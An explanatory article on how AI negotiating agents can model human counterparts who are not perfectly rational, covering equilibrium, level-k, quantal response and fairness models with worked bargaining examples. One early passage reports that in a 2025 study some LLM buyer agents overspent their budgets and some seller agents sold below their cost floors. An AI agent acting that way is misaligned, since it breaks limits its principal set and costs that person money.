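# How AI Agents Negotiating for Users Should Model Human Counterparts Who Are Not Perfectly Rational

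## What the agent has to predict, and why equilibrium theory is not enough

An AI negotiating agent is a program that bargains over a price or other terms on behalf of a person or company. Researchers were building such agents long before ChatGPT, but since about 2023 most new ones have run on a large language model (LLM) that works from written instructions. The other party is often a human, and the agent's results then depend heavily on how well it predicts what that human will do. Game theory provides a ready-made prediction based on the assumption that everyone reasons perfectly and wants only money, but this prediction is wrong about real people often enough to cost the agent's user money.

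Suppose a woman has an agent negotiate the price of a used bicycle for her. She is the agent's *principal*, and the man selling the bicycle is the *counterpart*. She would pay at most $200, and he would take no less than $140. These are their *reservation prices*, the worst price each would accept rather than walk away. Any price between them, in the *bargaining zone*, leaves both better off than no deal. The width of the zone, $60, is the *surplus* they divide. At $160, she gets $40 of it and he gets $20. If his minimum were $210, there would be no bargaining zone, and the agent's best option would be to give up early.

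A person's reservation price depends on their *walk-away option*. The woman's limit is $200 because a similar bicycle across town costs $185, plus $15 to fetch it. If somebody else buys that bicycle, her limit rises and her bargaining position gets worse, whatever the agent says in the chat.

The agent knows its user's limit but has to guess the counterpart's. Designers usually write the user's limit into the agent's instructions. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a test of LLM agents trading second-hand goods, the instructions tell the agent to line up alternatives before committing, to avoid revealing its "true ceiling or urgency", and to walk away from overpriced listings, all without lying. LLMs do not always respect even plainly stated limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), buyer agents with a budget negotiated with seller agents with a cost floor, and some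 buyers overspent while some sellers sold at a loss. Both sides were machines, so neither had to predict a human's behavior.

### Where AI already bargains with people

Walmart is the largest known case. Its suppliers negotiate with software from Pactum, and Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that the retailer was using it at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. The figures usually cited are from around 2023, when, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, Pactum put the average saving at 3% and said that Walmart had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once. The article also reported that roughly 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human. The 3% is the vendor's own figure and may have little to do with bargaining skill. According to a June interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026), companies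 never negotiate with the vast majority of their suppliers because they lack the staff. If so, without the bot there would mostly be no negotiation, and even a mediocre bargainer would save something.

Evidence on haggling bots in shops is thinner. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions Nibble, a bot that let customers of the online clothing retailer ASOS haggle over prices, but it relies on a 2024 account, and ASOS may have stopped using the bot since.

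Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace in China, comes closest to the bicycle example. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM agent that answers buyers there for individual sellers who are away or haggle badly. Thousands of sellers tried it. One component extracts the buyer's latest price from the chat, a second chooses a move (counter, refuse, close), and a third writes the message. The second component is also instructed to anticipate what the buyer might do next, but this forecast relies entirely on the LLM's general sense of how people behave. With all components in place, the share of test dialogues ending in a deal rose from 55% to 69%. The full system's prices were less impressive, averaging 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the seller's lowest acceptable price and 1 is the asking price. *Alibaba's secondhand goods platform employs AI* (Fan, 2025) reported that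 45 million customers were using Xianyu's AI functions by November 2025. The company said its agents covered the whole transaction but gave no separate count for bargaining.

More such products are on the way. In October 2026, Elon Musk announced that his team was building "Hagglebot", a bargaining program for businesses, according to IT之家's *马斯克要让AI帮企业“砍价”* (2026). He did not give a launch date or explain how it would bargain. Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) reported in November that Meta, OpenAI and others are also rolling out agents that shop for consumers, and that Amazon and some other retailers block them.

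### The game worked backwards

A *best response* is the action that gives a player the best outcome, given what the others are expected to do. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own. When players take turns, theorists find the equilibrium by *backward induction*. They start with the last move, work out what the player would do there, and then do the same for each earlier move.

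In the *ultimatum game*, the shortest bargaining game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers the smallest positive amount.

Ochs and Roth (1989) studied longer versions in the laboratory. In one of them, two players divide 100 points in at most three stages. Player 1 proposes in stage 1, player 2 in stage 2, and player 1 again in stage 3. If the last proposal is rejected, both get nothing. Each stage of delay multiplies player 1's points by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4. Economists call these numbers *discount factors*. Player 2's lower discount factor makes them more impatient and therefore the weaker bargainer.

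Solving the game means working backward from stage 3, an ultimatum game in which player 1 can take all 100 points. After two rounds of shrinkage, those points are worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36 to player 1, so player 2 must offer something worth as much in stage 2. A share accepted in stage 2 shrinks only once, and 60 × 0.6 = 36, so player 2 has to offer 60 and keeps 40, which are worth 0.4 × 40 = 16. In stage 1, player 1 therefore offers 16 and keeps 84. Player 2 accepts because 16 is exactly what waiting would bring, and by convention a player accepts when indifferent.

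In Fu and colleagues' 2026 rerun of this game, people playing against another human made an average opening offer of 41.7 points, and almost nobody offered 16.

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 alternating-offer model, the best known in the field, players can go on making proposals forever, so there is no last move to reason back from. Instead, each proposer offers the other player exactly what refusing and proposing next would be worth to that player. Let *x* be the share player 1 keeps when proposing, *y* the share player 2 keeps when proposing, and δ₁ and δ₂ their discount factors. Then 1 − *x* = δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*, which gives *x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). If δ₁ is 0.6, δ₂ is 0.4 and player 1 proposes first, player 1 keeps about 79 points and player 2 gets 21. In equilibrium, the players' relative patience determines the split, and the first offer is always accepted.

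These equilibrium predictions depend heavily on the number of stages. With the same discount factors, the equilibrium opening offer is 0 if the game has one stage, 40 if it has two (because player 2 could take everything in stage 2, worth 40 after discounting), and 16 if it has three. Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, ran games of this family under three ways of making delay costly and found that behavior was not sensitive to the number of periods under any of them. The equilibrium reasoning also assumes that both players keep track of when the game will end. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025), a theory paper, models a responder who would accept anything in the last period but loses track of time. He may refuse the final offer because he does not realize that it is final.

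Equilibrium theory still predicts the direction of some effects correctly. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) analyzed millions of real online negotiations and found that the party with more bargaining strength typically did better, as the theory predicts. It also found that people split the difference between the two current positions, which the theory gives no particular reason to expect. A designer can reasonably use the theory to judge who is in the stronger position, but it is a poor predictor of what a particular person will accept.

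### How the perfectly rational forecast loses money

The obvious loss comes from offers that people refuse. In the three-stage game, an opening offer of 40 leaves the agent 60 points, so the agent averages 54 if nine in ten people accept. An offer of 16 leaves it 84. Ignoring anything the agent might recover after a refusal, the lower offer does better only if more than 64% of people accept it, and ultimatum-game experiments give little reason to expect that.

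The agent can expect to earn very little after its first offer is refused, and equilibrium theory misleads more badly here. In equilibrium, player 1 can count on 36 points even after a refusal. Fu and colleagues observed 130 rounds between humans, and player 2 refused the first offer in 15 of them. Eleven of those 15 rounds ended with no deal, one settled in stage 2, and three settled in stage 3. Even if player 1 had taken every point in the four rounds that settled, the average after a refusal would have been about 11. Fifteen rounds is a small sample, but the gap between 11 and 36 is large. An agent that expects too much after a refusal will take too much risk with its first offer.

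An equilibrium agent will also misread the offers and refusals it gets. Suppose a human player 2 turns down 35 points. If she wants only money and calculates correctly, she must expect more from waiting. Stage 2 points are worth only 0.4 each to her, so she must be planning to keep at least 88 of the 100, and the agent would expect a counteroffer of 12 or less. In the human games, the average counteroffer after a refusal was 27. The agent would turn that down too, because it expects to get all 100 points in stage 3. It would then propose to keep everything and very likely end with zero.

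The bicycle agent also does not know the seller's minimum and must infer it from his behavior. Equilibrium theory handles such cases by assuming that each side draws correct inferences from the other's moves. In *An Experimental Study of Buyer-seller Negotiation with One-sided Incomplete Information*, Rapoport, Erev and Zwick had sellers bargain with buyers who alone knew what the good was worth to them. The subjects' behavior did not support the equilibrium and fit limited rationality better.

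Equilibrium agents have mostly not done well against people. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) surveys the agents Kraus's group built. The first negotiated a fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. When it played its equilibrium strategy, it never compromised, because the equilibrium agreement did not change over time. Its human opponents grew frustrated and often left without a deal. In a later game about trading resources, the equilibrium agent was generous in the first round and very selfish in the last. People accepted the generous offers, which earned it little, and refused most of the selfish ones. It scored lower than human players did, while an agent with a learned model of human responses scored higher than both.

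There was one exception, which Kraus calls very surprising. In a three-player game with one customer and two competing suppliers, an equilibrium agent playing the customer outscored people in the United States, Israel and China. It asked for far more than human customers did, and people agreed. Kraus guesses that competition between the suppliers made the harsh offers acceptable. That seems plausible, and it suggests that a bicycle buyer with three sellers to choose from can rely more on equilibrium theory than a buyer with one. But the equilibrium agent failed as a supplier because it relied on human customers to reach their goal on the game board, and some never did, even with all the resources they needed. Kraus's group then gave the agent a probability that the customer would fail, estimated separately for each country, and made it more averse to risk. With those two changes, it also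 outscored people as a supplier.

### What to predict, and about whom

For each message it might send, the bicycle agent needs to forecast three things: the chance that the seller accepts, the counteroffer he will make if he doesn't, and the chance that he stops replying. The chances of acceptance at every possible price form an *acceptance curve*. The counteroffer matters because answering $150 with $155 suggests that the seller will settle for less than if he had answered with $190. Equilibrium models like Rubinstein's leave out the chance that he stops replying, because in them the first offer is accepted. Yet this forecast can matter most to the principal, since a seller offended by an offer of $100 may stop replying before the agent can offer $150.

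People depart from the ideal player in at least three ways, and each needs a different kind of model. Some reason only a step or two ahead. Some choose noisily, so they may refuse an offer they would have accepted the day before. Others want things besides money, such as a fair split or not being made a fool of. An agent that treats these preferences as mistakes will forecast wrongly, because explaining the arithmetic may correct a mistake but will not change what someone wants.

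The agent's next move should depend on why the player refused 35 points. If she has not thought about stage 3, pointing out what she could lose by waiting may persuade her to accept. If the refusal was a slip, the agent can repeat nearly the same offer. If she finds the split insulting, only a better split will help, and repeating the old one may end the talks.

The three causes can produce the same behavior. In the three-stage game, a player who cares about fairness might open with an offer of 40, somewhat short of half. A selfish player who looks one stage ahead and treats stage 2 as the end would also offer exactly 40. Refusals are a little more informative. In 11 of the 15 refusals between humans, player 2 turned down more than her own counteroffer could have brought her after the delay. Ochs and Roth had seen the same pattern of refusals and counterproposals in 1989, and suggested that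 players valued something besides money. That is probably the best reading, though a player who forgot to apply the discount would do the same. The causes can also act together. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that learning, rationality and fairness all shaped the outcome, and its best-fitting account combined short-sighted adjustment from one round to the next with a tendency to refuse inequitable offers.

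## Choosing a model of human reasoning: level-k and quantal response

Economists have standard models of shallow reasoning and noisy choice, two departures from perfect rationality. In *level-k* models, people reason a fixed number of steps about one another. In *quantal response* models, people choose better-paying options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. Combinations of the two usually predict behavior in laboratory games better than either alone, and much better than equilibrium. However, predicting behavior better does not always earn more money, and in one classic bargaining game it earns almost nothing extra.

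### Reasoning a few steps

In the *guessing game*, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average cannot exceed 100, so a guess above 67 makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 67, a guess above 44 makes no sense either. Repeating this reasoning leads to the equilibrium, in which everyone picks 0.

Few people follow the argument that far. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994 that people differ in how many steps of reasoning they take, and Nagel applied a similar idea to this game in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). A level-0 player does not think about the others and picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level-0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be level-1 and guesses 22.2. In general, a level-*k*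 player chooses the best response to players at level *k* − 1.

Nagel ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people. First guesses averaged 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were near 33 or 22, and at most 10% reflected three or more steps of reasoning. Two thirds of 36.7 is 24.5, so a level-2 guess of about 22 would have come close to the target. The equilibrium guess of 0 would have missed by more than a level-1 guess. To do well, a player had to reason roughly one step further than the others.

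Level-k has an odd feature, which is that a level-2 player feels certain that everyone else reasons exactly one step. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced this with a more believable assumption. In their *cognitive hierarchy*, each player expects a mix of all the lower levels, in their true proportions, and overlooks anyone who reasons as far or further. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, so a single number τ, the average number of steps, fixes the share of every level:

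share of level *k* = e^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!

With τ = 1.5, there are one and a half times as many level-1 players as level-0 players. A level-2 player therefore expects 60% of the others to guess 33.3 and 40% to guess 50 on average. The expected overall average is 40, so the level-2 player guesses two thirds of that, or 26.7. A level-3 player guesses 23.9, compared with 14.8 in the level-k model. Extra steps of reasoning change behavior less in the cognitive hierarchy model because higher-level players still account for players at the lowest levels.

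Camerer and colleagues suggested 1.5 as a reasonable value of τ for games in general, but their own estimates varied widely with who was playing. In guessing games, τ was about 1 for a group of chief executives and a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers, and 3.7 for game theorists. In one version of the game, τ roughly doubled when the stakes rose from $1 to $4 per person.

The same paper also measured how much each theory's forecasts could improve a player's earnings, which is useful to an agent's designer. It compared real players' average earnings with what a player would have earned by giving the best response to each forecast. The maximum possible improvement was the gain from knowing exactly how often people made each choice. Across five sets of games, the cognitive hierarchy's forecasts achieved between 17% and 71% of that maximum. Equilibrium forecasts achieved between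 −4% and 39%, and in one set a player who followed them would have earned less than the average real player.

People might stop after two or three steps because the guessing game is confusing. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) tested this in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* with a game that makes each step as easy as possible. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious starting point is 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and a level-3 player for 17. Of 108 economics students, 74% asked for one of those three amounts. Only 20% asked for less, and they mostly described their choices as guesses. Since the steps in this game require almost no calculation, people probably stop because of what they expect of each other. An agent negotiating the price of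 a bicycle can safely ignore the possibility that the seller is reasoning four steps further than it is.

### A sealed-bid trade

Level-k can be applied to a bargaining game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed in 1983. A seller has a cost *c* and a buyer has a value *v*, which are their reservation prices. Each knows only their own and believes the other's is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The seller writes down an ask while the buyer writes down a bid. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade. Vincent Crawford later reworked the theory of such trades for level-k traders. The calculation below uses the simplest version, in which a level-0 trader names any number from 0 to 1 with equal probability.

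Consider a level-1 seller, who expects a level-0 buyer. If he asks *a*, the bid exceeds his ask with probability 1 − *a*. The bids that do so average (1 + *a*)/2, which makes the average price (3*a* + 1)/4. His expected gain is

(1 − *a*) × ((3*a* + 1)/4 − *c*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/2 + *c* − 3*a*/2 = 0, so the seller asks *a* = 2*c*/3 + 1/3. Even a seller with no costs asks for 1/3, because random bids are often high.

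Now suppose the agent is the buyer and knows that it faces such a seller. Because costs are uniform, his asks are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. A bid of *b* succeeds with probability (3*b* − 1)/2, and the average price when it succeeds is (9*b* + 1)/12. The buyer's expected gain is

((3*b* − 1)/2) × (*v* − (9*b* + 1)/12)

This is largest when *v* − 3*b*/2 + 1/6 = 0, or *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/9, if *v* is above 1/3. In the equilibrium that economists usually study, the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12. A level-1 seller asks for more than an equilibrium seller would, so the agent should bid slightly more than the equilibrium bid.

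For a buyer with *v* = 0.8, the two bids are 0.644 and 0.617. Against the level-1 seller, the higher bid succeeds 46.7% of the time and has an expected gain of about 0.109, while the lower bid succeeds 42.5% of the time and has an expected gain of about 0.108. Modeling the seller correctly therefore raises the buyer's expected gain by less than 1%, or 17 cents if one unit stands for $200.

The gain is this small because the payoff changes little when the bid is close to the best one. Bidding slightly more wins a few extra trades but raises the price in all the others, and the two effects almost cancel. The same happens in many pricing problems. A designer should compute how much a better model would add to the payoff before building it. In a sealed-bid trade like this one, the equilibrium bid is good enough.

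### Noisy choice

In the level-k calculation, the seller never errs. Real people do, and they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual way to capture this is the *logit* rule. If an option *a* is worth *u*(*a*) to a person, that person chooses it with probability

P(*a*) = exp(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*u*(*b*))

where the sum runs over all the available options *b*. The number λ is called *precision*. At λ = 0, payoffs make no difference and every option is equally likely. As λ grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best option.

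Suppose the bicycle seller, whose reservation price is $140, cares only about money. If his only options are accepting and keeping the bicycle, the probability that he accepts a price *p* is 1/(1 + exp(−λ(*p* − 140))). For three values of λ, measured per dollar, this gives:

| Offer | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $135 | 48% | 38% | 8% |
| $145 | 52% | 62% | 92% |
| $160 | 60% | 88% | over 99% |

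Each column is the kind of acceptance curve the agent needs. With λ = 0.5, the seller behaves almost like the perfectly rational player in equilibrium theory and will almost certainly accept $145. With λ = 0.1, the seller rejects the same offer more than a third of the time, and a higher offer is considerably more likely to be accepted.

In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended this idea from one person's noisy choices to those of everyone in a game. In their *quantal response equilibrium*, each player chooses noisily and correctly anticipates how noisy the others are. For example, consider an ultimatum game over 100 points in which the proposer can offer only 10 or 30. Both players care only about points, and λ is 0.05 per point for both. The responder accepts 10 with probability 62% and 30 with probability 82%, so offering 10 earns the proposer 56 points on average and offering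 30 earns 57. Because the proposer's choice is noisy too, she offers 30 about 52% of the time. If both players were perfectly rational, she would always offer 10 and he would always accept.

This example is easy to solve because the responder moves last, so we can calculate his probabilities first and use them to calculate the proposer's. In a sealed-bid trade, each side's probabilities depend on the other's, so a computer has to search for a set of probabilities that are consistent with each other. The example also shows that noise can make offers more generous even when nobody cares about fairness, so generous offers are weak evidence of a preference for equal shares.

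In a level-k model, players choose the best response to mistaken beliefs about others, while in a quantal response equilibrium their beliefs are correct but they don't always choose the best response. Real people plausibly make both kinds of error.

### Combining the two

Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model already combined level-k and quantal response. In this model, which researchers now call *quantal level-k*, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds noisily to level-0, and a level-2 player responds noisily to what they believe level-1 players do. The model has five parameters: two for the shares of the levels, two for the precision of level-1 and level-2 players' responses, and one for the precision that level-2 players attribute to level-1 players.

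*Quantal cognitive hierarchy* is simpler. Each player expects the true mix of lower levels, as in Camerer and colleagues' model, but responds to it by the logit rule. If the levels follow a Poisson distribution and everyone has the same precision, the model has only two parameters, τ and λ. In the sealed-bid trade, a level-1 seller who follows the logit rule would ask for 2*c*/3 + 1/3 more often than any other amount. But his asks would be widely scattered, because asking for slightly more or less than that barely lowers his expected profit.

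*Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, presents a framework that contains both families of models. In this framework, the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a quantal response model in which players underestimate how closely other people's choices follow payoffs.

### Which model predicts best

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compared these models on ten published datasets containing 142 games and 13,863 human choices. Every game had two players who moved once and at the same time. In most games, each player had three options.

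They fitted each model's parameters on nine tenths of the games and scored the model on the rest, rotating until every game had been used for testing. They then repeated this nine times with new random splits. The score was the probability that the model had assigned to what people chose, so a high score required accurate probabilities, not just a correct prediction of the most popular option. An agent also needs accurate probabilities from an acceptance curve. Testing on unseen games mattered because, within a dataset, a model's rank on the games used to fit it matched its rank on new games only 45% of the time.

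Equilibrium did worst overall. In 82% of the games, every equilibrium assigned zero probability to at least one action that someone took, so the researchers had to mix in random choices before they could score it. Random choices made up well over half of the best-fitting mixture. Equilibrium did unusually well on one dataset, whose subjects were senior finance and accounting students. This may hint that it predicts professional counterparts better, though the students are only one group.

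Models with only noisy choice predicted better on five datasets, and models with only limited reasoning predicted better on five others, including the pooled data. Of the published models, quantal level-k was the best overall. On the pooled data, the plain cognitive hierarchy gave people's choices a probability about 10⁹⁰ times as high as random guessing did, and quantal level-k gave them one about 10¹⁰⁹ times as high. These ratios are so large because they multiply small advantages across many choices, but individual choices remain hard to predict.

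The fitted parameters suggested that level-2 players believed level-1 players were far noisier than they were. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that level-2 players were instead expecting a mixture of level-1 and level-0 players, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. They tried 29 variants, and the two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy model scored about 10¹¹⁰, slightly better than quantal level-k with five parameters. A few larger variants scored higher, but less reliably. They recommended the two-parameter version, starting from τ = 1.12 and λ = 0.20.

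An agent's designer can reuse the first number more safely than the second. A τ of 1.12 means that about 33% of people are level-0, 37% level-1, 20% level-2, and 10% level-3 or higher. This τ is lower than Camerer and colleagues' 1.5, although the plain cognitive hierarchy model fitted the same data best with an even lower τ, between 0.70 and 0.76. Random level-0 players are the only source of noise in that model, so a low τ probably reflects noise as well as shallow thinking.

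The λ of 0.20 applies to payoffs measured in cents, because the laboratory games paid small sums. For payoffs in dollars, it is 20. A bicycle seller with that precision would refuse an offer $1 above his minimum about twice in a billion offers, which is absurd. People evidently attend less closely to a dollar in a $150 deal than in a game worth a few cents. Designers therefore have to re-estimate λ for negotiations of the size and kind they care about.

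A newer and larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 simple games with two options per player. They scored predictions on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained on the choices, which predicted best. Equilibrium scored 24%, while a model that combined one step of reasoning, logit noise and risk aversion scored 82%.

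The plain cognitive hierarchy, without logit noise, is less dependable. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, had 4,500 people play 1,500 new variants of the 11–20 game. Language models instructed to reason at different levels gave people's choices 1.48 times as much probability as the cognitive hierarchy did and 1.38 times as much as equilibrium did, so the cognitive hierarchy did slightly worse than equilibrium. Many of these games had an option that was best whatever the other player did, and equilibrium theory is strongest in such games.

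### Where the reasoning starts

All the step-by-step models start from level-0 players, and most studies assume that these players choose at random. This assumption is convenient but implausible. Nobody selling a bicycle worth $150 is equally likely to ask for $5 and $500, and no buyer expects him to be. The assumption describes how level-0 players behave and also determines what all higher-level players are responding to.

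Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, replaced random choice with a weighted mix of four simple rules and some randomness. The first rule favors the option with the highest possible payoff, the second favors the option with the best worst case, and the third favors options that could lead to the most equal outcome. The fourth applies when both players have the same options, and favors the one that has the highest payoff if both choose it.

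The new level-0 greatly improved the predictions of the level-k, cognitive hierarchy, and quantal cognitive hierarchy models. The two simpler models improved the most, leaving the three much closer in accuracy. Choosing a sensible level-0 may therefore matter about as much as choosing among the models. The equality rule had by far the largest weight of the four rules, which suggests that fairness influences even choices made without considering the other player's strategy.

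In the sealed-bid trade, an agent that assumes the wrong level-0 can earn less than it would with the equilibrium bid. Suppose the seller does not strategize and simply asks for his true cost, a natural level-0 behavior that researchers have used in auctions. The best bid against him is 2*v*/3, or 0.533 for a buyer with *v* = 0.8, and it earns 0.213 on average. The equilibrium bid of 0.617 earns 0.208 against him, and the bid of 0.644 that was best against a level-1 seller earns 0.204. Switching from the equilibrium bid to the level-k bid thus gains 0.0009 if the seller is level-1 and loses 0.0041 if he is truthful. The agent should stay with the equilibrium bid unless it is more than about 80% sure that the seller is level-1.

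In haggling, the listed price, a round number, or the midpoint between the current offers is a better candidate for level-0 than a random number. Data from past negotiations can show which ones people use.

### Objections

In 2008, Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of choices in any one game if the modeler may choose freely how errors are distributed. A modeler with that freedom learns nothing about people from a close fit. The modeler can get such a fit by giving each option its own error distribution. For example, suppose the errors attached to refusing an offer usually make refusal look slightly better than it is and occasionally make it look terrible. These errors can average zero, and the model will still predict that people refuse good offers most of the time.

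Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey answered this objection by restricting the errors. In their version, people must choose better-paying options more often than worse-paying ones, and improving an option must make people choose it more often. The logit rule satisfies both conditions, and data can contradict it. For example, it predicts that a seller who cares only about money, and whose only alternative is to walk away, will refuse a profitable offer no more than half the time. If most sellers refuse such an offer, no value of λ can fit their behavior, and the designer has to change the assumption about what sellers want. Wright and Leyton-Brown's method adds a further safeguard because it tests models on games that were not used to fit them, where being able to fit anything is no advantage. The objection is therefore correct about the unrestricted model but has little force against the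 logit version that designers would use.

A person's level also may not be a stable trait. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber estimated the same people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between the two. Even small changes to a game can shift the levels. When Arad and Rubinstein changed their game so that asking for 20 also won the bonus if the other player asked for 11, the share of players asking for 19 rose from 12% to 47%, and the share asking for 17 fell from 32% to 10%.

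This is a serious problem for any agent that labels a counterpart "level-2" and carries the label over to the next negotiation, but a smaller one for forecasts about a whole population. When Camerer and colleagues estimated τ on four sets of games and used it to predict the fifth, they lost only a little accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that a model with everyone fixed at level 2 could reach 96% on their scale, as long as the amount of noise, both real and expected, varied with the game. Games may differ mostly in how difficult people find them, and less in how many steps of reasoning people take. The agent should treat the levels as proportions in a population and expect more noise when the deal is complicated.

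The main objection to applying this evidence to negotiation is that nearly all of it comes from one-shot games in which players are shown a table of payoffs. In real negotiations, people take turns, see what the other side does, and do not know each other's reservation prices. A refusal may therefore be noise in the seller's choice, or it may mean that the seller's minimum is higher than the agent thought.

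Economists have extended both families to games with several moves, but the extensions are not clearly the best models of those games. Rampal (2022) tested a model in which players look only a limited number of stages ahead and are unsure how far ahead their opponent looks. It explained data from a multi-stage race game better than either a dynamic version of level-k or a quantal response equilibrium for sequential games. Bargaining over several stages probably resembles such a game more than it resembles the guessing game. Failing to look past the second stage is a different error from underestimating how cleverly the other side thinks.

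### Matching the model to the negotiation

For a final, take-it-or-leave-it offer, the agent can use a logit acceptance curve without levels, because the counterpart only has to compare accepting with refusing. The agent should estimate the curve's λ from deals of similar size, and the payoffs should include whatever the counterpart cares about besides money.

Levels of reasoning are most useful to model when both sides commit without seeing the other's move, as in sealed tenders or blind bidding. The quantal cognitive hierarchy is the best starting point in these cases, with a level-0 player who bids realistically rather than at random. The agent should compute its best bid under two or three plausible versions of level-0. If those bids earn nearly the same, as in the example above, it can use the equilibrium bid and focus on estimating the counterpart's reservation price.

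For back-and-forth haggling over a bicycle, a reasonable model has the seller choose noisily among accepting, countering and leaving, while looking only one or two moves ahead. This keeps the logit rule from quantal response, which has strong support, but replaces level-k's levels of reasoning about other minds with limited foresight. There is little evidence for this combination in real bargaining, so a designer should test it against a simple rule, such as splitting the difference, before relying on it.

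The choice of model also depends on the counterpart's experience. In the guessing game, the average guess moves close to 0 when the same group plays repeatedly. A supplier who negotiates similar contracts every month has had many chances to learn how the other side behaves, so quantal response equilibrium's assumption of correct beliefs is more plausible for her than for someone selling one bicycle.

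## Adding fairness and bargaining habits to the model

People often turn down profitable offers because they find them unfair, and models of shallow reasoning and noisy choice cannot explain this. *Social preferences across different populations*, which pools many ultimatum game experiments, reports that most people refuse offers of 20% or less. Logit noise alone would produce refusals no more than half the time. The agent's model therefore has to include fairness. It also has to include several bargaining habits, such as meeting in the middle, that are too regular to count as noise.

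### Refusing money

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. Participants divided between 4 and 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, seven of the 21 proposers offered half, and the average offer was 37%. When participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

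Later experiments produced similar numbers. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders refused 16% of offers. The refusal rate is low because few proposers risk a low offer. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that responders almost always accept 40% to 50%, but that acceptance falls quickly toward zero for offers below 20%. A proposer who knew these rates would earn the most by offering about 40% or 50%.

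Higher stakes make people less likely to refuse an offer, but the effect is small. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, increasing the total by 48% reduced refusals about as much as raising the offer by one percentage point of the total. But half of the experiments had $10 or less at stake, so the data are weak evidence about supply contracts worth millions.

The results also vary across societies. When Joseph Henrich ran the game with Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, they offered 26% on average. He and his colleagues then studied 15 small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 26% to 58%. Differences between industrialized countries are less consistent. One study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant regional differences in offers, but responders in Asia refused more often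 than Americans, and responders in the eastern United States refused more often than those in the west. Because responders differ this much within one country, nationality is a poor basis for predicting what an individual will accept.

What people consider fair also depends on what each side has put in. In most of these experiments, the money was a gift from the researchers, so an equal split was the obvious standard. Güth and Reinhard Tietz instead auctioned the two roles. Güth and Kocher report that proposers paid about twice as much as responders, and that offers then clustered around a third of the money. A bicycle seller who has just spent $40 on new tires may think he deserves more than half of the surplus.

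### Putting a price on inequality

In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple formula for this behavior. If a person receives *x* and the other side receives *y*, the outcome is worth

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

to that person. The number α measures how much they mind having less than the other side, and β how much they mind having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1 and no larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Economists call this dislike of unequal outcomes *inequity aversion*.

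Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game gets a share *s* of less than half. The proposer gets 1 − *s*, which is 1 − 2*s* more than the responder. Accepting is therefore worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Refusing leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0. The responder accepts if *s* is at least α(1 − 2*s*), and solving for *s* gives the smallest acceptable share:

*s* = α / (1 + 2α)

A responder with α = 0.5 accepts 25% or more, and one with α = 1 accepts 33% or more. As α grows, the threshold approaches 50% but never reaches it.

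In the bicycle sale, the surplus is $60, so a seller with α = 0.5 wants at least $15 of it and will accept no less than $155. However, his minimum depends on how large he believes the surplus is. If he thinks the buyer would pay at most $170, he believes the surplus is $30 and will accept $147.50. Learning that she would pay $200 raises his minimum by $7.50, even though the bicycle is worth no more to him. This is one more reason for the agent to keep its user's limit private.

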